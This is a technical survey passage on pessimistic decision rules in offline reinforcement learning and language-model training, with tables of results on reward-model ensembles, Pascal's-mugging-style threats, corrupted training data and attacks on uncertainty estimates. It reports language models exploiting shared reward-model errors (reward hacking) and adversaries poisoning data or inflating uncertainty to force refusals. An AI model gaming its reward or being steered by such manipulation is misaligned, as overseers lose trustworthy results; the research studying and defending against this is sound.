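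To apply the idea to simulated robots, Ni and colleagues train 100 models of the environment and let the agent practise in imagined episodes, each using one model throughout. Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of situations it has not reached. Short episodes make this worse because they end with an estimate of all later rewards. If the agent values each reward 1% less for every step of delay, an error in that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Ni and colleagues therefore let episodes run for hundreds of steps, and use disagreement among the models to decide when to stop an episode instead of what the agent should avoid. An episode stops only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Lowering this threshold to a level that 10% of the recorded data exceed reduced the average score on 12 D4RL datasets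 from 80.1 to 22.5.

Across 33 datasets, the Bayesian agent was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderately varied data, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow data. Pessimistic methods keep their advantage on this last group, especially in the mazes, where the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment averaged 64.9 and the Bayesian agent averaged 28.8. The best pessimistic methods of this type also had higher averages on the other three groups of tasks, although the gap on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets was only 83.6 to 80.1.

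Methods differ in many design choices besides the penalty, so comparing them does not isolate the penalty's effect. Ni and colleagues therefore also added penalties of different strengths to their own agent.

| Tasks | No penalty | Strength 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, with narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
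| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The averages are evidence against strong penalties, but the test favours the unpenalized agent, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version and kept them fixed. (The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.) The effect of the penalty also varied widely between datasets. For the one-legged "hopper" robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on data of medium quality and from 24.5 to 48.2 on data from random behaviour. Each dataset needed a different penalty strength, and Ni and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, chose settings by testing agents in the true environment, which someone with only a fixed record could not do.

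### Protection against wrong rewards

Pessimism can also help when an agent is trained on the wrong goal. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets, pessimistic agents trained on these rewards still learned to move well without falling over, and sometimes did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

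This works because recordings often end when something goes wrong. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, a robot that stays upright earns 0.5 per step, and someone reverses the sign, so that the recorded reward is −0.5. An agent that adds up only the recorded rewards will prefer to fall after ten steps, for a total of −5 instead of −50. A pessimistic agent has no data about the 90 steps after the fall, so it assumes the worst. If the lowest possible reward is −1, the agent values those steps at −90 and the whole episode at −95. It therefore prefers to stay upright, despite the reversed sign.

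Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximizes the reward it receives, subject to the constraint of remaining in situations like those in the data over the long run. If every way of remaining there is good, the reward hardly matters. Plain imitation does not take the long run into account. In a small grid world where recordings stopped whenever the agent touched lava, the pessimistic learner of Jin and colleagues reached the goal with all three kinds of wrong reward, while an imitator failed.

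They trained about 16,000 agents to find out when the protection works. For agents whose pessimism had been proven, it was strong on the hopper's medium and random data and on medium data from a two-legged "walker", where longer recordings generally had higher scores. It was also strong on most data from experts. It disappeared for a running robot whose recordings all lasted 1,000 steps, because an agent could stay within the data without running well. It was weak on varied data, which offered many ways to stay within the record, some of them bad. More varied data can therefore make a pessimistic agent worse if its rewards are wrong, although such data improve the best policy it could learn from correct rewards.

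The protection depends on how the data represent failure. For the hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that ended an episode before training on wrong rewards. If the data had instead recorded each fall as ending all further rewards, an agent with reversed rewards would have had a reason to fall. Pessimism can also keep the agent close to behaviour that the user does not want, even when the rewards are right, if the longest recordings show that behaviour.

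These findings complicate the comparison with the Bayesian agent. Part of a pessimistic agent's score on the hopper data may come from staying close to the recorded data rather than from learning from the rewards, and the hopper's medium and random datasets are among those where a penalty helped Ni and colleagues' agent most. The walker's medium data do not fit this explanation, since the unpenalized agent scored higher there than every other method.

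Users can exploit the effect deliberately. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from the data for a set of safety tasks, then trained agents on the remaining data with ordinary pessimistic methods. The agents committed few safety violations except on one group of tasks, and overall they performed about as well as specialized methods that were given the permitted level of risk. Someone must be able to recognize unsafe transitions, but the reward does not have to describe safety correctly.

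### Language models and the lowest of several scores

The reward models that developers use to train language models can overrate bad answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using several reward models together protects against this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model as the true ones and trained groups of five smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human judges.

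The experiments compared three ways to combine the reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, true quality never declined under the last two rules, which are pessimistic. Under the average, it eventually declined if the preferences contained errors. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

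This setup favors pessimism because the small models learn from the same large model that is later used to grade the results, so a flaw in the large model would never count as an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the answers of a language model trained to score highly. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining gave better results than those that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues had used. On a summarization task, the summary chosen as the best of 64 beat the original model's summary 90% of the time with ensembles that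 differed in pretraining, 87.3% with those that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model.

The ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all the reward models shared. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models differ mostly on borderline cases and extrapolate in the same direction far from their data, which is where the language model's outputs move during training.

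Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score worked less well overall than using the average or the other rules. One problem with using the lowest score is that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so it can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one of five models gives scores two points below the others' on some prompt, the lowest score is nearly always that model's, and the other four have little influence. They corrected for this by keeping the scores for each pair of answers close to zero on average, so this problem does not explain their result.

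Ordinary noise may explain the result better. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the lowest score is about 1.5 times as noisy as the average. The lowest score is useful against rare, large errors. Suppose each model independently overrates a random 1% of answers by ten points. At least one model then overrates about 49 of every 1,000 answers, which raises their average score by two points or more. The lowest score rises only when all five models overrate the same answer, which happens once in 10 billion answers. But if all five overrate the same 1% of answers, the lowest score for those answers rises by ten points, just as the average does.

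Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed this limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems from the average score of four evaluator models, each from a different developer. Its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. The experiment did not test training on the lowest score, but it showed that the evaluators had enough errors in common, or large enough individual errors, for training to exploit.

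Afrin and Shihab compared the combination rules directly in a small experiment, in which five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 maths problems. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, choosing by average score for 12, and using the best single judge for 9. In a separate test, they estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

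In their theory, adding judges eventually stops helping because averaging doesn't remove the error the judges share. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 1. When an agent picks the one of 32 answers with the highest average score, their upper bound on how much that score overstates quality is 2.9 with one judge, 1.8 with five and 1.3 with an unlimited number. The bound also rises slowly as the agent considers more answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable guarantee for averages, that gains in the measured reward carry over to the true reward. This guarantee requires the average score to be close to the true reward on the original model's answers, which isn't the case when the shared error is large.

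Researchers still develop rules based on the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on parts of the preference data and uses the lowest of the rewards they imply. It subtracts a typical value for the same prompt from each reward to cancel the arbitrary constants. Splitting the data makes errors from small samples more independent, but a bias in how people gave their preferences would still affect every part. Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's mixed results to the fact that it discards the other models' scores. A weakness of the variance penalty is that it can push an answer's score below every model's score. If eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the average is 0.8 and the variance 0.16, so a penalty of ten times the variance produces a score of −0.8.

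Pessimism can also replace other safeguards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a single reward model to give low scores to answers it might otherwise overrate. Language models trained with this reward model did better without a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, while those trained with the ordinary reward model needed the penalty. This suggests that when the scores are cautious enough, the penalty mainly prevents useful changes.

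Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious training on fixed data makes a model exploit its reward models more in later training. Their measure of exploitation rose from 31 to 43 to 146 across three increasing levels of caution. This is weak evidence, since three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They suggest that caution makes a model's answers less varied, but the measured variety was almost the same at all three levels. They also define exploitation as measured reward exceeding true reward. In most of their observations it was lower than true reward, yet they describe these gaps as signs that the measured reward was too high. The later training maximized the average score of three reward models, so the experiment did not test the effect of maximizing the lowest score.

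Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as answers that someone can check. Afrin and Shihab used such evidence to derive a bound on how much a search can exploit the judges. With 80 pairs of checked answers to maths problems, the bound was as large as the largest error possible on the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

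## Deliberate manipulation of a cautious agent's estimates

Nobody chose most of the errors in the previous experiments, but an adversary can choose an error and aim it at whichever input is easiest to influence. For a cautious agent, that input could be the list of scenarios, the estimated value of an option or the uncertainty attached to that value. Some tricks work only on cautious agents, because an agent that follows the plug-in rule ignores the uncertainty and weights each scenario by its estimated probability. But worst-case rules also guarantee a minimum result, which is valuable against an adversary whose powers have known limits.

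### Threats

A stranger demands payment from an agent and says that refusing will cost the agent 10,000. The agent gives this claim a probability of one in a million and believes that paying would prevent the loss. Under the plug-in rule, it pays at most 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01. Under maximin, once the claim is on the list of scenarios, the worst outcome of refusing is a loss of 10,000, so the agent pays up to 10,000, a million times as much.

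The other rules fall in between. The table uses the same settings as the plant operator's example.

| Rule | Calculation | Most the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.000001 × 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, α = 0.05 | 20 × 0.01 | 0.20 |
| KL budget, η = 0.01 | Worst-case probability of 0.0016 | 16 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.05 | 0.05 × 10,000 | 500 |
| Minimax regret | Half of 10,000 | 5,000 |
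| KL penalty, t = 2 | 10,000 − 2 × log(1,000,000) | 9,972 |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | 10,000 |

Under minimax regret, paying x causes a regret of x if the stranger is bluffing, and refusing causes a regret of 10,000 − x if the threat is real. The agent pays as long as x is below 5,000. The KL penalty gives almost no protection, since making the claim a thousand times less likely would reduce the payment by only about 14. A quantilizer's response depends on its base distribution. If people give in to such demands once in 1,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer gives in at most once in 100, however large the threatened harm.

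Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. In the original version, quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger instead promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. An agent using maximin refuses this offer, because the worst outcome of paying is losing the money and getting no reward. But an agent using minimax regret pays up to half of the promised reward, because missing a real reward would cause a large regret.

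The plug-in rule is vulnerable to both versions, because the mugger can keep raising the stakes. Its user can respond by giving larger claims lower probabilities. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who does this. He sets the probability of receiving x days of bliss at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000), so the expected reward from any single promise stays below a millionth of a day. The mugger then claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected reward becomes infinite. Pascal can switch to a probability that falls exponentially, but his only reason for doing so is that it lets him keep his wallet. Maximin doesn't allow even this defence, because lowering the probability of a listed scenario changes nothing unless it removes the scenario from the list.

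Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal may ignore the offer if many equally unlikely rewards could follow from refusing. The same idea stops a maximin agent from paying, and it needs only one counter-scenario. If the agent's list of scenarios also includes a rival who inflicts the same harm on anyone who pays, the worst outcome of paying x is −10,000 − x, and the agent refuses. But it would then also refuse if the stranger's threat were 90% likely to be real.

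### Thresholds, bounds and refusal

The most common reply is to ignore scenarios that are too implausible. This reply often comes up in debates about the precautionary principle, which tells officials to act against serious threats before there is proof. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes Stephen Gardiner's defence of maximin for cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable and people care little about what they give up by avoiding them. Gardiner adds that officials should count only credible threats. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic means assigning it at least a rough probability, so the threshold brings back some of the probability estimation that maximin was supposed to avoid.

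A threshold also gives the adversary a target. Suppose the agent ignores anything less likely than one in a million. If the stranger raises the agent's estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 in a million, the most the stranger can get rises from nothing to 10,000, while the plug-in payment rises by only 0.002. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the objection that precaution is too sensitive to such a boundary. He argues that the boundary may be vague but still separates clear cases, such as climate change on one side and the supposed health effects of 5G networks on the other. Unlike plain maximin with a threshold, his version of the precautionary principle also requires the response to be in proportion to the plausibility and severity of the threat, which would reduce the jump.

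It's also unclear what the threshold should measure. Hopster discusses a puzzle raised by Carter and Peterson about how to combine a stated probability with the quality of the evidence for it. A model might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model may be inadequate. An adversary can exploit this uncertainty by supplying a high probability from a source that is hard to check.

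A threshold removes protection against real but unlikely dangers. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. A threshold can also hide a larger danger that has many causes. If a plant could fail in 1,000 separate ways, each with a probability of 0.9 in a million, an operator with a one-in-a-million threshold would ignore them all, even though the total risk is nearly one in 1,000.

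Another reply is to limit how bad any outcome can be, for example by counting no loss as more than 1,000. The stranger can then get at most 1,000 from a maximin agent, which is still a hundred thousand times what the threat was worth under the plug-in rule without the limit. The agent would also pay nothing to reduce a real loss from 20,000 to 2,000, since both count as 1,000. Bounding utility also has a more general problem. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, while timid ones allow people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Bounded utility leads to timidity, and maximin is timid even without a bound.

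A policy of never giving in to threats removes the reason to make them. It fails if the person making the threat doesn't know about the policy or would carry out the threat anyway, and then the agent bears the full loss. Maximin does not by itself support the policy, because the worst outcome of refusing is still that someone carries out a threat, however rarely. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* adds that the policy solves only the version of the mugging with a threat, not Bostrom's version, in which the mugger promises a reward. A maximin agent already refuses that offer, so combining maximin with the policy handles both versions.

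But it does not cover warnings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes no threat and only implores Pascal to avoid the grave consequences of what Pascal is about to do. An agent that ignored all such advice would also ignore honest warnings, but if it believed all of it, it would again be open to manipulation.

Warnings create the same problem in public policy. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Officials following maximin would ban it. A competitor who wants a ban therefore only has to persuade them that the loss is possible, and doesn't need to dispute the $2 billion. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, but accepts it under some conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

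Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, compare the precautionary principle with the US security strategy of 2002, under which Iraq had to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Placing the burden of proof on the accused reduces the chance of missing a real attack, but it increases the chance of a needless war and lets an accuser trigger action with little evidence. They also observe that terrorists adapt to the measures against them. A government that spends heavily on the worst case it has identified may lead its opponents to choose a different attack.

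### Exploitation without false claims

An adversary can sometimes profit from an agent's caution by choosing when to reveal true information. Under maximin expected utility, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $50, so a trader can sell it to the agent for $49. The trader then reveals whether the coin "matches" a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn B, meaning heads with black or tails with red. The share of black balls in the urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and the rest are red. If the coin and ball match, the probability of heads equals the share of black balls, and if they don't, it equals the share of red balls. Either way, it could be anything from 40% to 60%, so the ticket's lowest expected value falls to $40. The trader can then buy the ticket back for $41, leaving the agent $8 poorer.

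This works only if the agent fails to plan for the news. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that the weakness is much more general. They assume that preferences are complete and transitive, that tastes stay the same and that people ignore possibilities their evidence has ruled out. Under these assumptions, anyone who prefers both bets on the coin to the corresponding bets on the urn must have a preference that will disappear or reverse no matter what they learn about the match. The argument does not depend on a particular theory of ambiguity or on the strong assumptions about foresight used in some earlier versions.

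*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can also gain by leaving a worker who follows maximin unsure which of several contracts applies. Suppose careful work costs the worker 1 and produces results X and Y equally often, while one free shortcut always produces X and another always produces Y. Under any single contract, one of the shortcuts earns at least as much as careful work, so the worker has no reason to work carefully. Now suppose the worker knows only that the contract pays either 2 for X alone or 2 for Y alone. Each shortcut might earn nothing, while careful work earns 1 on average under either contract, which just covers its cost. If the payment is slightly higher than 2, the worker chooses careful work. However, a worker who flips a coin to choose between the shortcuts gets the same average pay at no cost.

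*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) reports a more extreme case in auctions, a result by Bose and Daripa. When bidders use maximin with contamination, the seller can run a modified auction in which the price falls over time and capture almost all of the gains that the bidders would otherwise have shared.

This kind of exploitation has limits. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) studies a sender who chooses what information to give a receiver. If both follow maximin expected utility and the receiver sticks to plans made in advance, the sender gains nothing from ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, the sender benefits whenever she is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) also examines when a sender benefits from ambiguity.

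### Corrupted training data

An offline learner is vulnerable to anyone who can alter its data. The proof by Jin and colleagues assumes that the recorded rewards and next states came from the real environment. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and lets an adversary inspect the data and replace any ε fraction of the records.

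Some loss is then unavoidable. Suppose the data cover 100 combinations of state and action. At least one combination makes up no more than 1% of the records, so an adversary who can change 0.1% of all the data can change a tenth of that combination's records. This can raise its average reward by 0.1. If the combination now looks 0.05 better than the best alternative, the learner can't tell whether it is really 0.05 better or 0.05 worse. Whatever the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases. In general, the unavoidable loss is proportional to d × H × ε, where d is the number of features (here, combinations), H is the number of steps and ε is the corrupted share of the data. More data doesn't help if ε stays the same. Once ε reaches 1/d, the adversary can change all the records for at least one combination.

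If the data cover all the features well, the learner can come close to this limit without pessimism. Zhang and colleagues replace ordinary regression with a robust version that limits the influence of a few bad records. The added loss is then proportional to ε, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

When data is patchy, the learner needs a penalty that depends on ε, the corrupted share of the data. In the simplest case the penalty is proportional to H√(ε/ν), where ν is the combination's share of the data. This part of the bound on the loss grows with √ε, so cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by a factor of 10, instead of the 100 that linear growth would give.

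Zhang and colleagues use a two-option example to show why the learner must know ε. Suppose there are a million records, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Option 1 accounts for 2% of them, with an average reward of 0.75, and option 2 accounts for the rest, with an average of 0.50. The learner could see this same data whether or not an adversary had changed it. If the data are clean, option 1 is better by 0.25. If an adversary changed 1% of the records by turning half of option 1's results from 0 to 1, option 1 is really worth only 0.25.

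| Corrupted share the learner allows for | Lower bound for option 1 | Lower bound for option 2 | Choice | Loss if clean | Loss if 1% is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard penalty) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two rows leave out the small penalty for random noise. The standard penalty is only about 0.01 for option 1, because random error is small with 20,000 records. The allowance for corruption at 1% is 0.5, and it would stay at 0.5 with a billion records. A learner that is guaranteed to find the best option in clean data must choose option 1 here, so it has no protection in the corrupted case. A learner that could run new trials would test option 1.

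Ye and Yang improve this rate in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) by weighting each record according to the learner's uncertainty about it. For linear models, the added loss is proportional to ζd/n, where ζ is the total corruption and n is the number of episodes. This matches the lower bound, but the learner still has to know ζ. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends the approach to learning from people's preferences.

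Penalties can also become so large that the guarantee is useless. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies records with more features than episodes, where only s of the d features matter. A learner that doesn't know which ones matter has to set its penalties for individual states and actions too high, even when the data are clean. The paper proposes a method that is still pessimistic but avoids these separate penalties. With patchy data, the method's bound grows with √(sε), compared with √(dε) for Zhang and colleagues. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller, ignoring constants.

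This protection takes a lot of computation. The most accurate regression method Tran and colleagues consider has a squared prediction error proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data, but it is impractical for large problems. A method that runs in reasonable time has a squared error proportional to √ε. If 0.01% of the data is corrupted, the typical error is then proportional to 0.1 instead of 0.01.

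*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) reports that, in experiments with neural networks, some standard offline methods perform much worse on corrupted data, while those based on implicit Q-learning (IQL) are less affected. IQL never estimates the value of actions missing from the record, so it doesn't need a penalty to keep such estimates down. It is still sensitive to false records of what happened next, because these produce occasional extreme values in its training targets. A variant called RIQL addresses this weakness.

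Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, find that even robust methods fail when the corruption affects observations or several parts of the data at once. They changed the training procedure to steer it toward network weights where small changes hardly affect the training error. This consistently improved both IQL and RIQL on D4RL data with random and adversarial corruption. The change does not make the agent more pessimistic, so robustness to bad data depends on more than the size of the penalty.

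### Pushing uncertainty up or down

An adversary may change only the uncertainty, not the estimated values. In the earlier example with three actions, an adversary could make the learner lose 0.30 by lowering action C's penalty, or 0.20 by raising action A's. These changes would not affect an agent without penalties, though in this example it picks C anyway.

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that such changes are possible. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv altered images so that a model's confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The predicted labels stayed the same, so a user who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The changes to the images were smaller than those in standard attacks, but they severely degraded the uncertainty estimates from several popular methods.

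*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compares several types of uncertainty estimate for labelling whole images and for labelling regions within them. Attacks aimed only at the uncertainty changed it more than attacks that also had to produce a wrong label. This matters for cautious agents because an adversary can make one do nothing by raising its uncertainty, without giving it false beliefs about the options themselves.

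The adversary may not need to know the right answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a medical system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. Someone could make the system refuse to diagnose anyone by raising the uncertainty for every patient. Adding the same amount to every penalty doesn't change the ranking of the penalized options, but it can make them all worse than a default with no penalty, such as "refer to a doctor" or "do nothing".

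That paper examines a defence called adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs. Another option is to calculate the penalty from something that doesn't change when someone alters the current input, such as the number of trusted records about an action. That number is less informative than a network's own estimate, and anyone who can add false records can still manipulate it.

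### What an adversary inside the ambiguity set can do

The best argument for worst-case rules in this setting takes one line. Let V(a) be the lowest expected utility of option a over the ambiguity set M. If the adversary can choose any distribution p in M, even after seeing the agent's choice, then

expected utility of a under p ≥ V(a).

Maximin expected utility picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility, V, so no other listed option has a better guarantee. The agent doesn't have to predict what the adversary wants or how clever it is.

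In Troffaes's coin example, a gambler whose best guess is a 35% chance of heads bets on tails, which pays 4. If an adversary sets the chance of heads at 70%, the top of the range, this gambler's expected payoff falls to 1.20, while the maximin gambler still gets 2.35. In the example with corrupted data, the learner that allows for 1% corruption is guaranteed about 0.49, while the standard pessimistic learner can end up with 0.25.

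Economists use the same guarantee to design rules for dealing with people who have private information. In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026), a designer has a prior probability distribution for one part of that information and no distribution for the other. She considers every distribution consistent with what she knows and chooses the rules whose lowest expected payoff to her is highest. Her expected payoff is guaranteed to be at least that amount under any of those distributions.

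The guarantee holds only if the adversary cannot change M. The stranger's threat changes M by adding a scenario. A maximin agent that pays 9,999 to avoid a possible loss of 10,000 has technically kept its guarantee, but before the threat it was guaranteed to lose nothing.

An agent can make manipulation harder by basing M on evidence that the adversary does not control. For the learner with two options, someone could check ten of option 1's records, chosen at random, against an independent source. If an adversary has changed half of option 1's records, this check will find at least one false record 99.9% of the time. If all ten are correct, the learner can reduce its allowance for corruption and choose option 1.

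## What calibration guarantees can repair

A forecaster's track record can also help an agent choose its ambiguity set. If past forecasts matched outcomes in certain respects, the agent can exclude many patterns of error from the set. Excluding them sometimes removes any reason for caution, but only if the match continues in the cases where the agent acts.

### Partial calibration

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study forecasters that are calibrated in some respects but not in others. Let f(X) be the forecast for a case X, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster passes a test function h if

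E[ h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) ] = 0,

so that its errors average zero when weighted by h. If h is always 1, passing means that the forecasts are right on average. If h is 1 for forecasts of at least 0.75 and zero for the rest, passing means that the forecasts in that range are right on average.

Let q(v) be the true frequency of the event among cases with a forecast of v. The ambiguity set contains every function q consistent with the tests the forecaster has passed. The robust agent applies maximin expected utility to this set. If the forecaster has passed every possible test, q(v) must equal v, and the robust rule is the plug-in rule. If it has passed none, q could be any function, and the robust rule is ordinary maximin.

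For the cases in between, let val(p) be the highest expected utility available when the true probability is p. For each forecast v, the agent first finds the probability p that minimizes

val(p) + p × Σᵢ λᵢ hᵢ(v),

and then picks the best action for that p. The weights λᵢ, one for each test, come from a separate optimization over all the forecasts, and they keep the shifted probabilities consistent with the tests. The robust agent therefore still maximizes expected utility, but it uses a forecast that an imaginary opponent has shifted.

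### Why decision calibration is enough

Suppose the doctor's patients fall into four groups of equal size, with forecasts of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. Treatment is worth 4p − 3, so the plug-in doctor treats the first two groups. If the forecasts are right, this gains an average of 0.30 per patient across all four groups.

Decision calibration requires only one test for each action. The average forecast must equal the true frequency among the patients the plug-in doctor treats, and also among those left untreated. The average forecast in the treated groups is 0.90. Their true frequencies might be 0.95 and 0.85, or 0.80 and 1.00, but both pairs average 0.90, so treatment is worth 4 × 0.90 − 3 = 0.60 per treated patient. The plug-in doctor therefore gains 0.30 per patient, averaged over all patients, under every q in the set.

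No other policy can guarantee more than the plug-in rule, because the set always includes the possibility that the forecasts are exactly right, in which case no policy does better. Extra caution lowers the guarantee. For example, a doctor who treated only the 0.95 group could be sure of just 0.05 per patient, because that group's true frequency might be 0.80.

The table shows how the robust choice changes as the forecaster passes more tests.

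| Groups in which the forecasts are right on average | Robust choice | Guaranteed value per patient | Worst case for the plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Treat nobody | 0 | −1.50 |
| All patients together | Treat nobody | 0 | −0.70 |
| Three bins: 0.95; 0.85 with 0.60; 0.40 | Treat the 0.95 group | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Treated patients; untreated patients | Treat the 0.95 and 0.85 groups | 0.30 | 0.30 |
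| Each forecast separately (full calibration) | Treat the 0.95 and 0.85 groups | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the middle bin has an average of 0.725, just below the treatment threshold. In the worst case, every patient in it has a probability of 0.725, so the robust doctor treats none of them. The forecaster passes more tests here than under decision calibration, but one bin combines patients from both sides of the threshold.

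The maximin doctor described earlier used a higher threshold to guard against every forecast being too high at once. Decision calibration rules out that case, because if forecasts are too high for some treated patients, they must be too low for others. Redescribing the outcomes also has no effect now, because it adds the same term to both options and so doesn't change which patients the plug-in doctor treats.

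Kiyani and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the forecaster passes further tests, and that one forecaster can be decision calibrated for several users with different utilities. If each test may be off by up to ε, the plug-in rule's guarantee is within m × L × ε of the best possible one, where m is the number of actions and L is how steeply utility changes with the forecast. With m = 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.08 per patient.

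The guarantee holds only on average, so it does not protect any single patient. It also does not show that the plug-in choice is best. For example, the true frequencies in the untreated groups could be 0 for the 0.60 group and 1.00 for the 0.40 group, and treating the 0.40 group would then add 0.25 per patient.

Decision calibration also needs far fewer samples than full calibration when there are many possible outcomes. The number needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes, whereas full calibration can require exponentially many, as *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which introduced decision calibration, shows. The computation can still be hard, as *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows.

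### Gains and costs on two datasets

Someone who buys a forecasting model may not be able to make it decision calibrated, but ordinary training often ensures that it passes some test. If the model has a linear final layer and training has fully minimized the squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, which is the test h(v) = v. Kiyani and colleagues derived a robust rule from this test alone and tried it on two datasets. In one, the agent uses a forecast of daily bicycle rentals to choose among three staffing levels, and in the other it uses a forecast of Californian house values to choose among three levels of investment.

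The experiments measured average utility on ordinary test data and under two artificial shifts in the outcomes, each designed to hurt one of the two rules. The shifted outcomes still passed the test, so an agent could not have detected either shift by repeating the test.

| Test data | Bicycles: plug-in | Bicycles: robust | Houses: plug-in | Houses: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
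| Shift that hurts the robust rule most | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Shift that hurts the plug-in rule most | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

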